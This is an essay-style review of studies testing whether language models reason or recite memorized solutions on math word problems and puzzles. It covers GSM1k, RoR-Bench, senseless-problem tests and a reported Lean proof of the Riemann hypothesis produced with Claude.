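Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for contamination directly in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write GSM1k, 1,205 new problems that resemble those in GSM8K, without using language models. A second group solved each problem independently, and the researchers dropped any problem for which the answers differed. They also matched GSM1k to GSM8K by the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers.

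GSM1k seems well matched to GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

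A model that had only memorized GSM8K would fail almost completely on GSM1k, and none of the models did. The largest drops were about 8 percentage points. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, and Google's Gemma and a few other families showed a weaker tendency to do so. OpenAI's GPT models, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

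Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company kept test problems away from only its largest model. They suspect that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, whether or not it has also seen the test. Their explanation is plausible, but they infer it from one family of models, and nobody outside Mistral could check the training text.

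Memorization also explains only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose training text is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, had almost no drop. Developers can fit a model to a test without training on it, for example by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

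Results on GSM1k show that these models do more than look up stored answers, but they can't rule out reliance on familiar types of problem, because GSM1k was designed to be as similar to GSM8K as possible.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, looked for this kind of reliance in five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a model got a problem wrong, they found a grammatically similar problem that it had solved, and had a language model rewrite the failed one in that style. In one example, a dragon breathes fire 1,000 feet. Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far with a magic gemstone, and the question is how far outside the flames she can stand and still hit the dragon. The model first answered 1,200 feet. After a light rewrite that shortened the sentences, it gave the correct answer, 200.

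Rewriting the problems raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 48.3% to 59.7% and a Llama model's from 75.4% to 83.3%. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers retested only the problems a model had failed. Its score couldn't go down, and it might have solved some of those problems after any rewording. The strongest of the five models, from the Qwen family, gained only 4 points.

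### Which documents shape an answer?

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced answers back to the training text. They used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data.

The most direct way to measure a document's influence would be to train the model again without it and see how its answer changes. This is far too expensive, so they estimated the effect instead:

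influence of x ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f(θ) is the log-probability of its answer, and L(x, θ) is its loss on document x. ∇ gives the direction in weight space in which a quantity rises fastest, and H describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights. A document has a positive influence if giving it slightly more weight in training would have made the answer more likely.

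Ruis and colleagues ranked the documents for 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones per model. Each mathematical question asked for a two-step calculation such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a simple equation, and the models wrote out their steps. The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in the 500 documents ranked most influential for it. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

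For 13 of the 20 two-step calculations, Ruis and colleagues found documents elsewhere in the sample that contained the result of at least one step, but those documents had little influence. The influential documents often showed how to do a calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that explained how to find a slope, as a formula or as program code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, even though the numbers were different. This mostly wasn't true of questions that looked similar but required no calculation.

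This is good evidence that the models had learned procedures from many documents and could apply them to new numbers. It seems to conflict with the results for GPT-J, but GPT-J had to answer immediately, and a product like 23 × 18 is hard to work out without intermediate steps. Cohere's models could write down their steps, and Ruis and colleagues chose types of question that each model got right at least 80% of the time.

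The main weakness is that 5 million documents are only a small part of the training text, so the sample could be missing a few very influential documents that contain the exact answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and they don't claim that models never retrieve a memorized solution. The idea that models learn procedures from text has since influenced how researchers train them. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn more from ordinary text, code and mathematics if they first train on abstract, rule-based data with no meaning in itself.

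### When the old solution is wrong

A model that has learned a procedure still has to recognize when to use it. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Recitation over Reasoning* with RoR-Bench, a set of problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level. Seventeen people collected classic puzzles and exercises that leading models could solve, then changed each one as little as possible to make it need a completely different solution. They couldn't change only the numbers. They produced 158 pairs of text problems, about half of them mathematical.

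In one pair, a boat travels at 15 km/h in still water, and the river flows at 3 km/h. In the original, the boat sails downstream for 8 hours, and the question is how long the return trip takes. It covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and returns at 12 km/h, so the answer is 12 hours. In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream for 8 hours and covers only 3 × 8 = 24 km. The return trip then takes 2 hours, but OpenAI's o1 answered 12.

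The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five attempts. For the last column, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problem contained no errors and that they should follow its literal meaning.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 80.0 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
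| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 13.2 | 13.5 |

These drops are far larger than those on GSM1k or GSM-Symbolic, where the old method still worked. Reasoning at length slightly improved Claude's results on the original problems but not on the altered ones.

The models may have treated the changes as typing errors and answered the question the user seemed to intend. When instructed to read the problems literally, o1 regained 11 of the 56 points it had lost, so this may explain some of the errors but probably not most of them. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, partly because the model became too strict. For example, when asked whether a game was fair, it replied that the problem didn't define "fair".

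Thirty-two of the altered problems have no solution, and the models did especially badly on these. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive away from each other, and the question is when they will meet. But these problems don't account for the low scores, since o1's accuracy on the other altered problems is only 34%.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recite solutions instead of reasoning. Their results show that a familiar problem can trigger a familiar solution even when a single word rules it out. But the benchmark consists entirely of problems designed to trigger this mistake, so the scores don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. They also compare the models only with one another, not with people, many of whom fall for trick questions too.

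In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) report that people do better than models on puzzles of this kind. They made 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles, changing the details so that the usual answer was wrong. Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 had near-perfect scores on the originals, but their accuracy fell sharply on the variants, often because they repeated the standard solution. People also did better than models on the riddle about the cowboy and his horse.

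### Problems that make no sense

Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed 213 studies from the perspective of mathematics education and found that researchers mostly test language models on standard problems, which a solver can answer by applying arithmetic to the given numbers without thinking about the situation. So they also tested five OpenAI models on 39 classic problems that require more thought. In one, Steve has four planks of 2.5 meters and wants to know how many 1-meter planks he can saw from them. The answer is 8, not 10, because he can't join the leftover halves. Others, such as the one about the captain's age, have no sensible answer.

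The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers. For a problem without a sensible answer, the model had to decline or change the problem so that it made sense.

| Model | GSM8K | Classic problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8 | 71.8 |
| o3 | 98.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.0 | 80.0 |

o3 solved all 213 standard problems in the test sets on each of five attempts. These included 20 questions from PISA, an international school test, on which 15-year-olds average 41%. But when a problem made no sense, o3 calculated an answer without comment 29% of the time. The models usually declined to guess when asked to work out a captain's age from obviously unrelated numbers, but they did worse when the flaw was less obvious.

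Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models have perfected a superficial way of solving word problems and "do not make sense" of them. They attribute this to next-token prediction. Their results make it hard to accept next-token prediction as the main reason, because all five models generate text token by token, yet the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% to 80%.

It can also be reasonable to answer the question that the user probably intended. People who set a word problem usually want a number, and the prompt described the task as solving "a mathematical word problem". Strohmaier and colleagues make a similar point about children, who may know that an answer is absurd but believe that the teacher expects one. They still score the models strictly, counting an answer as unacceptable if the model notices that the problem makes no sense but solves it anyway. GPT-4.1, for example,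 remarked that a negative number of peaches was unusual and then carried on. Such answers made up 16% of o3's responses to problems that make no sense.

If the models were mainly following what they took to be the user's wishes, clearer instructions should help a lot. On the unsolvable problems in RoR-Bench, GPT-4.5 improved from 13% to 58% when Yan and colleagues told it to read literally and showed it another unsolvable problem. DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 3% to 11%. This explanation fits some models much better than others. It doesn't fit the drifting boat problem at all, because that problem makes sense as written and has a simple answer.

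### Newer models

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in any of these tests of altered or senseless problems. When Yan and colleagues presented RoR-Bench at a conference in December 2025, they cited o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of top models. Many of the original puzzles and their altered versions are now public, so a high score from a newer model would be hard to interpret. Disguising the problems only partly solves this. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes moving probability exercises into new stories to keep models from retrieving the solutions, but some models still recognized the originals.

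Puzzles generated by a computer program avoid this difficulty because each one is new. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) includes tests on Snowflake, a relative of sudoku. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 puzzles. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, in under a minute. The two sets came from different versions of the program, so easier puzzles may explain part of the improvement. Still, the October models couldn't have memorized the answers.

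The newest models can still misapply familiar conventions. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tests models on 50 mazes that they must navigate step by step. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, while no earlier model solved more than 4. Both newer models did much worse when a maze contained a switch and a gate, and the study attributes their failures to applying a familiar convention to an unfamiliar object. This mistake resembles o1's treatment of the drifting boat, although mazes differ from word problems in many ways and the models also lost track of where they had been.

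### A proof that nobody had written

Recall can't explain a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved before. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI newsletter, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that Lean's community certified the proof the next day. Claude's training text couldn't have contained this proof.

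Claude had help from Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude must also have drawn on a great deal of mathematics it had learned from people, as any mathematician would. But knowing the techniques isn't enough to combine them into a proof that had eluded everyone since 1859. If this is still pattern matching, it uses patterns so abstract that people would ordinarily call it reasoning.

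The proof is not evidence about GPT-2, BERT or GPT-J, which are far smaller and had to answer without working through any steps. It also does not change the explanation for Graph2Tree's errors on SVAMP. It does undermine the argument that no language model can reason because they all just predict the next token, since Claude also generates text this way. The failures of simpler models probably have more specific causes, such as their size or training.

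It also doesn't follow that Claude will reliably notice a changed word in an easy problem. Lean rejects any faulty step, so a model writing a proof in Lean can find a mistake and retry as often as necessary. A model answering a question about a drifting boat usually gets one attempt, and nothing alerts it if it has solved the wrong problem.
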